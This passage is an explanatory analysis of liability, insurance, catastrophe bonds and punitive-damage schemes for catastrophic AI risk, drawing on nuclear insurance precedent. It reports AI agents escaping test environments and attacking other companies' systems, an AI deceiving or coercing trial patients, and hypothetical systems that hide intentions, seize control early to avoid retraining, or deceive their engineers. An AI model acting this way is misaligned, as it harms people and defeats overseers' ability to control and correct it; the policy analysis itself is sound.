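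Trout, who works for an AI insurance start-up, replies that cyber insurers have priced major attacks fairly well. In 2017, the NotPetya attack cost insurers $3 billion, but claims came to only 32.4% of the premiums that cyber insurers collected. Losses rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which he attributes to the pandemic, and then returned to normal.

These figures show that insurers charged enough overall but, as Trout acknowledges, not that they charged careless clients more. Insurers also protected their profits by excluding many catastrophic losses, so an insurer could be profitable for years without making any of its clients safer.

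Insurers can also refuse to cover clients that lack a particular safeguard. Some cyber insurers require multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity as well as a password. Trout suggests that AI insurers could require protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. An insurer can do this without setting an accurate premium, but it must know which safeguards work, and that is much harder to learn for a catastrophe that has never happened.

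Trout also argues that even a premium based only on size would discourage developers from releasing their systems too quickly or too widely. In Shavell's terms, it would reduce their activity level even if it didn't increase their care.

### What insurers offered in 2026

Many insurers were trying to limit their exposure to AI. In late 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. The insurers cited lawsuits such as the solar company Wolf River Electric's suit against Google for at least $110 million over false statements in an AI-generated search summary. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. AIG said it had no plans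 to use its exclusions yet.

In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for most US commercial insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI. AI Central describes one that removes cover for both physical injuries and harms such as defamation, and another that leaves cover for physical injuries in place. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that by October, Verisk was considering more exclusions, including one for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction.

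The insurance broker Aon estimates that over 90% of the AI risks insurers cover fall under policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude them, so a business may not find out whether it has cover until it makes a claim. In October, Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, told leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would recommend clients look elsewhere. Marsh represents the companies that buy insurance, so it has an interest in keeping cover broad.

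Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI, but the limits are low. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, which is 0.04% of the damage from Hurricane Katrina. Trout names several start-ups competing in this market, including Armilla AI, Testudo and his own employer. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if it existed, but that it doesn't.

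Even a small policy can provide information about safety. Hindustan Times says that before insurers cover a model, they often run simulations to find out how likely it is to make mistakes, which amounts to an outside audit.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' computers. Insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley then reviewed their cyber policies, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*. Most insurers were clarifying how existing policies applied to AI instead of adding exclusions, but some were discussing exclusions for events in which a single model caused losses at many companies. Such exclusions would remove the cover that victims of an AI catastrophe would most need.

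*When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, considers who would have had cover when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that July. The victim of such an attack might well be able to claim on its own cyber policy, since typical policies cover unauthorised access whether the intruder is a person or a program. The developer is in a weaker position, because its cyber policy may not cover an attack on someone else, and a policy for professional mistakes generally applies only if the developer is accused of doing something wrong.

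Insurers could use these incidents to learn which precautions to look for. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* suggests asking whether a named person is responsible for each AI agent and whether controls stop the agent from reaching systems it doesn't need. Shavell's result depends on insurers being able to check such precautions. But a company can have a named supervisor and a written policy without being any safer, so insurers would also need to test whether the controls work.

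### Why an AI catastrophe is hard to insure

*Solving the Judgment-Proof Problem* (Logue 1994) describes two ways insurers can set premiums: experience rating, which uses a client's past losses, and feature rating, which uses the safety of its activities. No AI developer has caused a catastrophe, so experience rating would treat them all alike. Feature rating requires insurers to know which features make a catastrophe less likely, and there is little evidence on this. The summer's incidents added little, since Reuters found no reports that they had caused damage.

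Insurers have sometimes coped with rare disasters when they knew what to prepare for. Trout points out that life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well. Other insurers hadn't foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily on policies that replaced the income of closed businesses. The attacks of 11 September 2001 also surprised insurers, and affordable terrorism cover became scarce afterwards. Trout wants AI insurers to search systematically for threats they haven't yet foreseen.

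AI losses may also happen together, as Kevin Kalinich of Aon warned. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1-in-100 yearly chance of a $100 million claim. It expects to pay $1 billion a year on average. If the claims are independent, the chance of more than 25 in one year is below 1 in 10,000, so $2.5 billion would cover nearly every year. If instead all 1,000 clients use the same AI model, and the claims come from a flaw that affects them all at once, the insurer has a 1-in-100 chance each year of owing $100 billion. The average loss is the same, but the insurer needs 40 times as much money available to cover the claims.

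An AI catastrophe could also cost more than insurers have. A $10 trillion disaster would cost about nine times the surplus of the US property and casualty insurance industry. An insurer that promised to cover such a disaster would be judgment-proof itself, so it would have too little reason to supervise its clients.

Insurers avoid promising too much by setting a limit on each policy, but the limit also affects their decisions. Logue describes a victim who sues for $100,000, has an even chance of winning and offers to settle for $40,000. If the policy pays at most $50,000, the insurer would rather go to trial, which costs it $25,000 on average, even though settling would be cheaper for the insurer and its client together. A limit also gives the insurer, like a firm that can't pay in full, little reason to demand precautions that would make a catastrophe less severe but no less likely.

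### Trout's mandate

Trout doesn't expect insurers to start covering AI catastrophes without government intervention. He proposes a law requiring each of the few companies building the most capable models to buy perhaps $2 billion or more of insurance. The policies would cover specified catastrophes, such as failures of critical infrastructure or harm from biological weapons. They would exclude ordinary product accidents, because customers already give developers a reason to prevent those.

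He contrasts this with requiring many AI companies to buy about $100 million of cover for a wide range of accidents. Insurers would probably compete to sell such policies, but they would set prices based on claims as they came in and spend little time studying each company. An insurer selling a few very large policies would have good reason to hire specialists and study the risks in advance.

Trout would also stop developers from meeting the requirement with an insurer that they own and that covers only them. He would not let them hold enough assets instead of buying insurance either, because he wants an outside organisation to check their safety.

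Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. He expects few or none to offer much more than $500 million. To fill the gap, he would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they failed, he would have the government make the insurance industry provide the cover jointly, as American nuclear insurers already do.

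In a mutual, every developer would help pay for the others' accidents, so each would have a reason to press the others to be careful. The mutual could also borrow engineers from its members, who know much more about AI than insurers do. As the only insurer of these risks, it would have more reason to pay for safety research, because no competitor could take its clients afterwards.

The money would make little difference to the largest developers. If the annual premium were 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. The cover would add less than 1% to the $237 billion Anthropic has available. The mandate would therefore have to work mainly through the insurer's supervision.

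A mutual might not be a strict supervisor, because the companies it supervised would own it. If insurance were mandatory, a developer that the mutual refused to insure couldn't operate legally, and developers might be reluctant to give their own insurer that power or see it used. Trout also warns that under a negligence rule, a sole insurer might try to keep safety standards low, because courts often judge a company by what is normal in its industry. He prefers strict liability, under which low standards wouldn't protect the insurer from claims.

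### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to raise money from investors for hurricane and earthquake losses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI.

An AI developer would set up a separate company to sell the bonds and keep the investors' money in safe assets. Each year, the developer would pay investors a coupon, much like an insurance premium. If no catastrophe happened before the bonds matured, investors would get their money back. If one did, some or all of the money would go towards paying for the harm. Victims wouldn't have to rely on the developer being solvent, because the separate company would already hold the money.

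The bonds would need a precise rule for when to pay. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of resources, would be faster, but the event might not turn out to be a catastrophe. The bonds could also pay once AI losses across the industry reached a set total. This would avoid arguments about which developer was responsible but give each developer less reason to be careful. AI Frontiers suggests setting the money aside when a measurable event occurs and paying it out after a court confirms liability.

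Investors would demand a high return because the risk is new and hard to estimate. AI Frontiers assumes that they would expect to lose an average of 2% of their money each year and would want an extra four to six times that amount:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of bonds. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years if regulators required the bonds or investors became more confident.

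Investors may be harder to find for AI catastrophe bonds than for hurricane bonds. A hurricane has little effect on most share prices, but an AI catastrophe would probably cause technology shares to fall just as the bondholders lost their money. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by also betting against technology shares.

To encourage safety, AI Frontiers proposes charging each developer according to an independent rating of its precautions. The rating would have to be reliable, and the price difference large enough to influence developers. If a developer with $100 million of bonds could reduce its coupon from 14% to 10% by becoming safer, it would save $4 million a year. That is little for a company that AI Frontiers says may already spend hundreds of millions on safety and compliance.

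The bonds could pay out only the money they held. Bonds worth $500 million would cover 0.4% of the damage from Hurricane Katrina and 0.005% of a $10 trillion disaster. They would pay nothing after human extinction, and investors wouldn't charge for that risk, because they would be dead whether or not they had bought the bonds. Two developers equally likely to cause a $1 billion disaster could therefore pay the same coupon even if one was far more likely to cause extinction, unless the safety rating accounted for the difference. They could also pay the same insurance premium, for the same reason.

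AI Frontiers argues that the bonds would still make extinction less likely by encouraging developers to be safer, and Trout makes a similar argument for insurance. This is plausible for precautions that help prevent both smaller disasters and extinction, such as stronger limits on what AI agents can access. But premiums and coupons based on expected payouts would give developers no reason to take precautions that prevent only extinction.

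## What does nuclear power show about capped liability and a state guarantee?

In the 1950s, American companies that wanted to build nuclear reactors could buy only $60 million of liability insurance, far less than the harm a bad accident could have done. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the industry's liability and promised public money on top of the insurance. Trout and others want to copy parts of the scheme for AI.

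### How the Price-Anderson Act works

The operator of a large American reactor must buy as much liability insurance for its site as insurers will sell, currently $500 million. The *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the reactors, gives an average premium of about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor. That is 0.22% of the limit, whereas insurers told Trout they would want 6% to 10% for AI catastrophes. The $500 million has to cover the whole life of the site, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance*.

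If an accident causes more harm than the site's insurance covers, the operators of all 95 large reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. A 5% surcharge can raise this to $165.9 million, which brings the total available to about $16.3 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) reports that operators need not pay more than $24.7 million per reactor per year. Victims of a very large accident could therefore wait almost seven years for the last of the money.

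The industry owes nothing above $16.3 billion. Congress has committed itself to consider further relief but hasn't specified in law where the money would come from. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which recommends a similar structure for AI, describes the government as covering whatever exceeds the industry's share, which the Act does not now guarantee.

The original Act included a state guarantee. Insurers would pay the first $60 million and the federal government the next $500 million, and nobody would owe anything above $560 million. In 1975, Congress required operators to promise to pay up to $5 million per reactor after an accident, and it reduced the public guarantee as this private money grew. When the 80th large reactor received its licence in November 1982, the operators' $400 million and the $160 million of insurance then available added up to $560 million, so the guarantee for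 large reactors ended. It remains for some smaller reactors, including those at universities.

Congress last extended the Act in 2024, by 40 years, to the end of 2065. The NRC had recommended extending it by only ten years because new types of reactor were on the way, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). The end date matters only for new reactors, since existing ones keep their protection as long as they run.

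### One defendant for every claim

After a severe release of radiation, operators give up most of their legal defences, which amounts to strict liability. A claimant must prove that the radiation caused an injury and what the injury cost, but not that anyone was careless.

For smaller releases, the standard is less clear. In May 2026, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether an operator that followed federal safety rules can still be liable under state tort law. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026) reports that following the rules protects operators in three federal appeals circuits but not in a fourth.

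The Act also channels claims to the operator. The operator's insurance covers anyone else who might be liable, such as the reactor's designer or a maintenance contractor, so victims don't have to work out which company made the mistake, and the companies don't each have to insure against the same accident. The drawback is that a supplier of faulty valves has less to fear from a lawsuit.

The main international treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, borrowed from the American scheme but go further by making the operator the only party that victims can sue. In the United States, victims can still sue a supplier, but the operator's cover pays the claim. A newer treaty, in force since 2015, adds money from its member countries. It would currently provide about $57 million for an accident in the United States, a small amount compared with the $16.3 billion.

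### What the scheme has paid

The largest claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and some families later returned what they hadn't spent. The insurers also replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families and settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

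The accident cost the insurers about $71 million in total, made up of $42 million for claimants and $29 million for expenses, according to a draft of the NRC's 2021 report to Congress attached to Hanson's *Response Sheet* (2021). Insurers had paid about $522 million over 243 alleged nuclear incidents by the end of 2018, although some of those claims fell under policies the Act doesn't require.

No accident has ever used up a site's insurance, so operators have never had to make the shared payments. Three Mile Island is good evidence that the scheme can pay modest claims quickly, but we can learn almost nothing from it about whether dozens of utilities would pay $15 billion after a disaster that might also have closed their own plants.

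The limit applies per reactor, so an accident at three reactors on one site, as at Fukushima, would have a limit of $47.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. It cites media reports that put the damage to the public from Fukushima at more than $90 billion.

### What the cap is worth to the industry

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because operators don't have to pay for, or insure against, harm above it. Supporters reply that the scheme has cost taxpayers little, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that it has brought the government a modest net revenue. Both claims can be true, because the risk of a rare disaster may impose a large expected loss on the public and still cost it nothing in most years.

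Multiplying the chance of an accident by the harm above the cap gives an estimate of the subsidy's value. The draft that Hanson reviewed gives a 5% chance over ten years of an accident that damages a reactor's core. If that figure covers all 94 operating reactors, the chance is about 1 in 19,000 per reactor each year.

The draft also includes cost estimates from operators' own risk studies. For the most extreme accident they modelled, estimated costs outside the plant range from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. The draft puts damages from Fukushima at more than $200 billion. The table uses these numbers to estimate a yearly subsidy per reactor.

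| Harm from a severe accident | Harm above the $16.3 billion cap | Subsidy if all core-damage accidents are this bad | Subsidy if one in ten is |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.05 billion | None | None | None |
| $56.8 billion | $40.5 billion | $2.2 million | $0.2 million |
| $200 billion | $183.7 billion | $9.8 million | $1.0 million |

So the subsidy could be nothing or almost $10 million per reactor each year, depending on how bad a meltdown is and how often meltdowns release much radiation. At Three Mile Island, for example, the core partly melted without any detectable effect on health.

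Limited liability would leave much of the harm unpaid even without the cap. If a utility with $30 billion and no cap caused a $200 billion accident, it would go bankrupt and leave $170 billion unpaid. Abolishing the cap would get those victims only $13.7 billion more.

The cap's effect on the operator's incentives could be larger. Under the Act, the operator that caused the accident pays the same amount per reactor as every other operator. A utility with $30 billion and one reactor would lose about $166 million in shared payments, whereas without the Act it might lose everything. Friedman's simplest proposal for AI is much harsher on the responsible company, which would have to spend all its own money before its rivals paid anything.

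### Did insurers or the regulator make reactors safer?

An operator has reasons besides liability to avoid a meltdown. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, almost 14 times what the insurers spent on claims and expenses, and the owners also lost the reactor. This incentive may not carry over to AI, because a developer whose model helped someone start an epidemic might lose its customers but would still have the model.

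*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) credits private organisations with much of nuclear power's safety. American Nuclear Insurers sends engineers to inspect plants and recommend improvements. A second insurer, owned by the utilities, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body that also inspects plants. Trout cites a case from a 1996 book by Joseph Rees in which INPO showed a utility's board the warnings that managers had ignored, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

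But INPO had also shown those warnings to the NRC. Trout himself lists the constant threat of government action among the reasons the industry's self-regulation worked, along with peer pressure and the fear that one accident would turn the public against every plant.

The NRC credits its own oversight. It tightened its rules after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and again after Fukushima, and the draft report cites a ten-year decline in events that could have led to an accident.

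Neither account can show how much safety would have improved without the other organisation, because every large American reactor has had the same liability insurer and the same regulator. Researchers have no uninsured or unregulated plants for comparison, whereas the studies of Bestfoods and of Michigan's fuel tanks had comparison groups. INPO's greatest success depended on both private inspectors and a regulator that could close the plant, so it is poor evidence for relying on insurers alone. Trout doesn't recommend that, and says insurance can't fully replace regulation.

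### Copying the cap for AI

Trout would make AI developers strictly liable for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. A law might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure or the target, such as critical infrastructure. The developer alone would be liable, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance.

He would make the developer the only defendant because it can usually prevent an accident most cheaply, especially when a system acts with little human direction. This would also stop several companies from buying insurance against the same loss, so insurers could offer more coverage. He defends the cap by arguing that premiums would be unaffordable without it and that advanced AI may bring large benefits to people who don't pay for it.

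One objection to a cap is that it creates the judgment-proof problem by law, because even a company that could pay for all the harm it caused wouldn't have to. Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what any company pays. If lawmakers set the cap well above what developers could afford and made them insure up to it, developers would have more at stake than they do now.

This is a good answer only while the cap stays above what developers can pay. Trout suggested in 2024 that a cap much greater than about $200 billion would reduce AI companies' activity without making them more careful. Two years later, Anthropic had about $237 billion in cash and a market value of $2 trillion. Under the formula in the earlier example, a developer with $2 trillion at stake would run five times the efficient risk of a $10 trillion disaster. With liability capped at $200 billion, it would run 50 times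 the efficient risk, unless its shareholders expected to lose the rest of their money for another reason, such as customers leaving.

Trout's claim that a higher cap wouldn't lead developers to take more care is also a guess about how precautions work. In the same example, raising the cap from $200 billion to $10 trillion would increase efficient spending on care from $53.0 million to $92.1 million a year and prevent $490 million of expected harm, if the developer could pay. Real developers might run out of useful precautions much sooner, but nobody has shown that they would.

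Nuclear companies also had a stronger case for a cap than AI developers do, because they told Congress they probably wouldn't take part without one. AI developers have no such cap, yet Anthropic alone has committed to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases.

### Charging for the risk in advance

Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* makes a different proposal for disasters too large for any insurer to cover. The government would indemnify developers, meaning it would promise to pay the damages they owed. In return, any developer training a model above a certain size would have to pay a fee for each training run, based on the estimated risk.

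Suppose a model creates a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of a disaster that would cause $10 trillion of harm. The fee for one year is the expected harm:

1/100,000 × $10 trillion = $100 million

Trout would charge per training run, so the payment would have to cover all the years people were expected to use the model.

The fee can make a developer careful even if the disaster would leave nobody to compensate, because the developer pays before anything happens. If better safeguards halved the risk, the fee would fall to $50 million a year, so the developer would gain by adopting them if they cost less than $50 million a year. A government can charge for the risk of extinction, although an ordinary insurer has no reason to.

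For extinction, the fee therefore buys an indemnity in name only and is really a tax. Trout accepts its description as a Pigouvian tax, which is a tax equal to the harm an activity imposes on others. Even for a survivable $10 trillion disaster, fees of $100 million a year would take 100,000 years to cover the payout, so taxpayers would have to provide nearly all of it.

Someone must also decide how much harm to charge for, and Trout would have a government agency do this. If the agency valued extinction at the $114 quadrillion calculated earlier, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of it would produce a fee of $114 billion. A fee that high, nearly half of Anthropic's $237 billion, would work much like a ban.

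### Asking experts for the price

Trout wants to take the probabilities from a regular, perhaps annual, survey of experts. They might estimate how likely an AI system trained with a given amount of computing power is to cause a particular disaster within a given time. Most respondents would be independent, but developers would have to take part too, because they know things about their own systems that outsiders don't.

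To reward honest answers, he would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn more for answers that are more common than the group predicted.

For example, suppose 40% of experts say the risk is above 1 in 100,000, but on average they had predicted that only 25% would say so. The experts who gave that answer earn a bonus because it was more common than predicted. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high will tend to expect more experts to agree than the rest of the group expects, so the honest answer seems the most likely to be more common than predicted.

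A developer would still want to report a low risk to reduce its fee. Trout suggests making the bonus large enough to outweigh this, or ignoring each developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Under the second option, developers could all save money by agreeing to lie, but each could raise its rivals' fees by breaking the agreement. He would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers. He would also bar participants from polling experts just before the official survey, since they could then copy the poll's result instead of using their own knowledge.

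The method encourages people to say what they believe, but their beliefs may be wrong. If most experts share a mistake, the survey results will reflect it. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing, and no test can check an estimate of the chance of extinction against experience.

The choice of survey question also affects whether the fee rewards care. Trout criticises the fees that the US government charged for its nuclear guarantee because they depended on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator couldn't reduce them by running the plant more safely. Yet he recommends basing the AI fee on effective compute, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Two developers that used the same effective compute would then pay the same fee, even if only one had good safeguards. For safer developers to pay less, the survey would have to cover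 particular safeguards or particular developers.

Otherwise the scheme could do more harm than good. A developer that pays a fixed fee and owes nothing after a disaster is in the same position as a fully insured firm whose insurer can't see its precautions. In the worked example, it would spend nothing on care and leave the yearly risk at 1 in 100. Under ordinary strict liability, a developer with $237 billion would cut that risk to about 1 in 24,000. In his later paper on insurance, Trout warns that a badly designed state backstop can create "severe moral hazard".

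Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with many contributors, a method called quadratic funding. Under the usual formula, a project with one $4 million contribution gets no extra money, while a project with four $1 million contributions gets another $12 million. Developers would therefore have a reason to support research that helps all of them, although one company could cheat by posing as several.

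### If the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten

If the correct fee is $100 million a year and experts underestimate the risk tenfold, the developer pays $10 million. It may then train a model that earns it $60 million a year, even though the expected harm is $100 million. If the experts overestimate the risk tenfold, the fee is $1 billion, and the developer does not build a model worth $500 million a year.

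The effect on care is less even. The table applies the earlier example, with $10 trillion of harm, to a fee that responds to the developer's precautions but is always ten times too low or too high.

| Fee | Yearly spending on care | Yearly risk of disaster | Expected harm | Care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times too low | $69.1 million | 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | $169.1 million |
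| Correct | $92.1 million | 1 in 1 million | $10 million | $102.1 million |
| Ten times too high | $115.1 million | 1 in 10 million | $1 million | $116.1 million |

In this example, underestimating the risk costs society $67 million a year, compared with $14 million for overestimating it. This supports setting the fee on the high side when experts disagree, though the example leaves out the value of models that a high fee would prevent.

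A developer whose fee is ten times too low runs ten times the efficient risk, while a strictly liable developer with $237 billion and no fee runs 42 times the efficient risk. A badly estimated fee can therefore reduce risk more than liability does, as long as the fee falls when the developer becomes safer.

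## Could companies be charged for a catastrophe after a near miss?

Trout's fee would require a government to estimate the danger of every large model before a company trained it. Weil would instead wait until a model harmed someone in a smaller accident, then use the victim's lawsuit to charge the developer for the catastrophe it had risked.

### Paying for a disaster that didn't happen

Weil's main example, which he describes on AXRP, is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some into joining. A few hundred of them fall ill and sue. Nobody wanted the system to lie, and Weil argues that the people who deployed it couldn't have ruled out beforehand that it would do something worse.

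This case is a near miss because the patients' injuries came from the same source as a possible catastrophe. Compensatory damages would cover only those injuries. Weil would add punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe, because no one could collect anything after a catastrophe happened.

A company with insurance also pays before a catastrophe, but it owes premiums every year. Under Weil's proposal, a company pays only if its system causes a smaller accident first.

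Weil builds on an economic theory of punitive damages by Shavell and fellow economist A. Mitchell Polinsky. Under their theory, if only one in four victims is likely to sue, a court should multiply the damages by four. But the other three victims in that example were actually hurt, and Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on injuries that never happened. He sees a closer parallel in criminal law, where attempted murder carries a longer sentence than an ordinary assault.

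### The formula

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for what each claimant should receive:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- S is the claimant's punitive damages.
- N is the harm to expect from disasters too large for anyone to collect damages. For each disaster, it is the chance of it happening multiplied by the harm it would do.
- CP is the claimant's compensatory damages.
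- CT is the total compensable harm to expect from the company's conduct, so CP/CT is the claimant's share of it.
- EP is the elasticity of the larger danger with respect to the claimant's injury, which measures how closely the two are linked. EA is the average elasticity across all compensable injuries.

If precautions that halve the claimant's expected injury also halve the chance of a catastrophe, EP is 1. If they reduce the chance of a catastrophe by only 10%, EP is 0.2.

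Suppose a medical AI system sometimes deceives patients (EP = 1) and sometimes miscalculates a dose (EP = 0.2), and each fault causes half of the expected compensable harm. The average elasticity is then 0.6. The deceived patients would receive five-sixths of the punitive damages, so the developer would have much more reason to fix the deception than the dosing errors.

The amount of insurance a company can buy determines which risks count towards N. Weil would start with a low limit, such as $10 billion, and let the company prove that it could insure itself for more. If it could buy $100 billion of insurance, ordinary damages would cover harm up to that amount, and only risks of larger harm would count towards N.

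### One incident, two possible awards

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. If each of the 8 billion people alive is valued at a round $10 million, extinction would be an $80 quadrillion loss, so N is $80 billion. The model also has a 10% chance of causing one smaller incident with $100 million of compensable harm. All the elasticities are equal, so EP/EA is 1.

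The award depends on what CT means. Weil defines it as the expected compensable harm, which is 10% of $100 million, or $10 million. If the incident happens, the award is:

$80 billion × ($100 million/$10 million) = $800 billion

The company has a 10% chance of having to pay this, so its expected charge is $80 billion, the same as N.

But Weil also writes that estimating CT is really a matter of working out how much compensable harm the system has actually done. After the incident, that is the full $100 million:

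$80 billion × ($100 million/$100 million) = $80 billion

The expected charge is now only $8 billion, a tenth of N.

Weil wants companies to expect to pay for all the harm they risk, and only the first reading achieves that. The second is easier for a court to apply because it doesn't require estimating how likely the incident was. The two readings give the same result if an incident is certain to happen.

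### When nobody can pay the punitive damages

Punitive damages were supposed to solve the problem of companies that can't pay for a catastrophe, but most developers couldn't pay an $800 billion award either. If the company had $237 billion, as Anthropic has, its expected charge would be at most 10% of that, or $23.7 billion, instead of $80 billion.

Punitive damages for near misses work better the more often near misses happen, because each award can then be smaller. Weil says that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the biggest loss a company can insure. If there are only 10, he thinks punitive damages probably won't lead developers to guard against the most extreme risks.

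With a $10 billion limit on each payment, damages for near misses could cover a $10 trillion disaster if there were 1,000 near misses per disaster. Covering extinction, valued at $80 quadrillion, would take 8 million near misses per extinction, or about 340,000 if the company could pay $237 billion. The example has only 100,000, so even Anthropic couldn't pay the full award.

Weil has since worked on increasing what developers can pay. He co-wrote the catastrophe bond proposal in AI Frontiers. The bonds would raise up to $500 million at first, less than 1% of even the smaller $80 billion award. He still supports punitive damages. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk that February in which he would present them alongside strict liability and compulsory insurance.

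Insurance may not help companies much with punitive damages. Some states, including California and New York, don't let insurers pay them, because the company would then escape the punishment. A company in those states would have to pay from its own money.

### Dangers that give no warning

An AI system that behaved well until nobody could stop it would cause no near miss, and so no lawsuit. Its developer would therefore expect to pay nothing, even though this is the most dangerous kind of system. Trout similarly objects that smaller harms correlated with uninsurable risks may be hard to find.

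Weil gives several reasons to expect some warnings. A system might care only about finishing its current task and not mind being caught afterwards. Or it might try to take control too early because it expected its developers to retrain it and change its goals. He also suggests that even if one system gave no warning, a slightly different version might have. Developers can't be sure in advance which version they are building, so they would still have a reason to be careful.

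Liability for near misses can also deter developers even if no near miss happens. If a developer expects that a dangerous system would probably cause one, it may build a safer system and never face a lawsuit. Weil would still prefer several cases to one, because the differences between juries would partly average out.

These replies are reasonable for clumsy or impatient systems but weakest for very capable ones, which could be both the most dangerous and the best at hiding their intentions. Weil accepts in *The limits of liability* that his method wouldn't work for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. He suggests elsewhere that governments might have to approve models before release in such cases.

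### Preventing the lawsuit instead of the catastrophe

A developer could also avoid punitive damages by preventing small incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, it might train its model never to lie to patients while leaving it just as willing to deceive the developer's engineers. Weil calls this a Goodhart problem, after the idea that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it.

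He argues that the elasticities help by putting most of the punitive damages on injuries that are hard to prevent without also reducing the larger danger. But the formula divides each elasticity by the average. If all injuries were equally weakly linked to the catastrophe, EP/EA would still be 1, and the awards would be as large as if every link were strong.

The formula has another protection, but it depends on what CT means and how much the company can pay. The table shows how much the company in the example would save, on average, by halving either the chance of extinction or the chance of the smaller incident. It leaves out compensatory damages, which are tiny by comparison.

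| | $800 billion award, company can pay it | $800 billion award, company has $237 billion | $80 billion award, company can pay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected charge | $80 billion | $23.7 billion | $8 billion |
| Saving from halving the chance of extinction | $40 billion | Nothing | $4 billion |
| Saving from halving the chance of the incident | Nothing | $11.9 billion | $4 billion |

The first column shows what Weil intends. If the company makes incidents half as likely without reducing the larger danger, CT halves and the award doubles to $1.6 trillion, so the expected charge stays the same. The company can save money only by making extinction less likely or by eliminating small incidents altogether, so that it never faces a lawsuit.

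A company with $237 billion would save nothing by halving the chance of extinction. The award would fall from $800 billion to $400 billion, but either amount would take everything the company had. Halving the chance of the incident would save it $11.9 billion, even if extinction remained just as likely. The smaller award does give this company some reason to reduce the chance of extinction, but no more reason than it gives to suppress the incident.

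Trout doubts that punitive damages would make companies much safer, because they are such an indirect signal. A company might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in research. If a company were sued for $80 billion, lawyers who reduced its chance of losing by one percentage point would be worth $800 million to it. Lawyers can do this after the incident, when it is too late for better safeguards to prevent it.

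### Asking a jury for the chance of extinction

In an American trial, a jury would normally decide the amount of the award. Weil expects each side to call its own experts, as parties already do in cases over injuries that are hard to value. The jury would decide how much risk the developer should have seen in the particular system when it chose to train or deploy it, without having to decide how likely AI in general is to kill everyone.

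The incident would be evidence of that risk, but Weil warns against reading too much into it. After the clinical trial, everyone knows that the system lies, though the developer may have had no way of knowing this beforehand. They also know that the system didn't kill them. Researchers could test the model after the incident to find out how much worse the outcome might have been.

Experts could still disagree widely about the chance of extinction. If one put it at one in a million and another at one in 10,000, N would be $80 billion on the first estimate and $8 trillion on the second. Trout expects courts to improvise their estimates, which would vary a great deal and miss much of the available information. But the expert surveys used to set the fee he proposes would have to rely on similar guesses.

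Weil replies that individual juries can be wrong as long as they aren't biased in one direction, because a company's incentives depend on the average award it expects. This is true only if the company can pay the larger awards. Suppose the correct award is $200 billion, but half of juries award nothing and half award $400 billion. The average award is correct, but a company with $237 billion would pay only about $119 billion on average.

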